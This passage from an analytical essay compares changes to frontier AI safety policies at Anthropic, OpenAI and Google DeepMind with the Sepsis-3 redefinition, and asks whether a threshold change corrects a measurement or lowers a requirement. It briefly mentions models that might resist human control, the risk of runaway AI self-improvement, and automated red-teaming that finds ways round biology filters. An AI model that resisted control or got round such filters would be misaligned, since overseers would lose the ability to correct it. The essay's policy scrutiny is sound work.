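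Version 3.4 also addressed the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose other sources of progress dry up, so that the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, but stays at ninefold with it. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, since two years of threefold gains also make a ninefold gain, but the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because a steady trend might continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

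That choice is reasonable if the danger is sudden acceleration, but less so if the danger is that people lose track of how a company's research works, because in the example AI already accounts for half the progress. Anthropic has acknowledged this second danger too. Zinner quotes its share prospectus as warning that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it relies more on Claude.

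The new wording did not end the disagreement. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the policy and METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the private evidence. Four days later, Anthropic made its own declaration, which it based on future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before that declaration, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

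Both statements can be true, but the rules don't clearly cover that case. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic judges to have crossed this threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement applies if the company's overall pace crosses the threshold but no single model does. Zinner also found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had put it in an amendment to the prospectus.

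### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labeled "beta", in December 2023. It graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through other policies. It turned some kinds of autonomy into research categories, which carry fewer fixed requirements.

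The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and 2026. The February revision recommended a security level for each dangerous capability. Google DeepMind presented these levels as advice for the whole field, and wrote that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September revision added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and expanded the treatment of models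 that might resist human control.

Anthropic's version 3.0 was therefore less of a break with the industry than it seemed. All three companies had made some precautions depend on competitors before February 2026, though Anthropic had done so in a footnote. OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to track because it requires an announcement. Anthropic's comparable check is internal. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway.

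Clauses of this kind can trigger one another. Suppose one company relaxes a safeguard because it believes a rival's is weak. The rival then cites that decision when it relaxes one of its own. Each step follows the rules, but both companies end up with fewer safeguards than either wanted. Sepsis has no real equivalent, because slow treatment at one hospital does not make prompt treatment less useful at another.

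### The checklist applied to Sepsis-3 and version 3.0

Neither the sepsis task force nor Anthropic published its reasons in the format of the 2017 checklist, so the answers below come from what each made public and from later research.

| Question | Sepsis-3 | RSP version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Organ failure replaced signs of inflammation | Company plans separated from advice to the industry; promise to pause removed |
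| How many cases are affected? | In one English database, patients with septic shock fell from 153,257 to 39,262 | No published count of models |
| What prompted it? | New biology, false alarms and missed cases | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, safeguards out of one company's reach |
| Does it predict outcomes better? | Clearly in intensive care, slightly elsewhere | Unknown, with no record of catastrophes |
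| Can people apply it consistently? | Mostly, but "adequate" fluid is still vague | Doubtful; Anthropic revised one threshold twice in five months |
| What are the benefits? | A clearer idea of the disease; better outcomes unproven | More public information about risk |
| What are the harms? | Possible delays in treatment, also unproven | Less pressure to stop; rivals may follow |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | The task force did not calculate this | Williams and Freund lean towards yes, depending on what Anthropic and others do next |

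The sepsis task force did best on the questions it could answer from hospital records. It did worst on benefits and harms, which it would have needed a trial to assess, and Simpson was right to ask for that kind of evidence. Anthropic explained in some detail what had changed and why, but did not publish how many models were affected. That should have been the easiest question for it to answer, because it could have gone through its recent models one by one, whereas a task force has to estimate how a new definition will affect millions of patients.

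### Correcting a measurement or lowering a requirement

A company that changes a threshold is correcting a measurement if it has found a better way to detect the same danger and responds to that danger as strictly as before. If it accepts more danger, or takes fewer precautions against the same danger, it is lowering a requirement.

Suppose a company requires strong security for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test. It then discovers that a model had memorised many of the answers, and replaces the questions. The model now scores 45%, so the company removes the strong security. If the company had instead kept the test and raised the cut-off to 80% because the security was expensive, it would have been lowering the requirement rather than correcting an error. The two changes can look the same to outsiders, because in both cases a model that used to need strong security no longer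 does.

SOFA-2 is mostly a correction, since the experts updated the signs of organ failure without changing what doctors should do about it. Removing the promise to pause lowered a requirement, even if Anthropic had good reasons. The new May 2026 wording for novel weapons is harder to classify, because Anthropic said the wording would track the danger better, but it is also harder for a model to meet.

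The most useful evidence would come from judging the same models under both the old and new wordings. Anthropic came close to this in August, when it indicated that its models might meet the old wording for novel weapons but not the new one. Readers could at least see that the rewording might have decided the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the thresholds since the previous report. A fuller version would state which safeguards the old rule would have required for each model and whether the company had them in place.

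Outsiders also need to know what the company knew when it changed the rule. Researchers register the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance so that they can't choose a more flattering one after seeing the results. Version 3.4 reworded the AI research threshold only a week before 15 July 2026, the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed it. Readers might suspect that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing the threshold, but that may be unfair, because the company declared the revised threshold met four months later. Anthropic could publish when the new wording was first proposed and what test results were available then.

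One of Anthropic's safety goals is a good example of how to keep such a record. In February 2026 the company gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that would find ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reproduces the original goal and deadline next to the outcome. In October the company judged that it had reached the goal, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. It assessed its own work, but used a standard it had chosen before it knew the result.

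Some of the evidence will have to stay private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Whenever a company changes a threshold, a reviewer with the same access could say whether any current model would have met the old one. That yes-or-no answer would reveal little confidential information, and it would tell outsiders whether the change had freed the company from a safeguard it would otherwise have had to apply.
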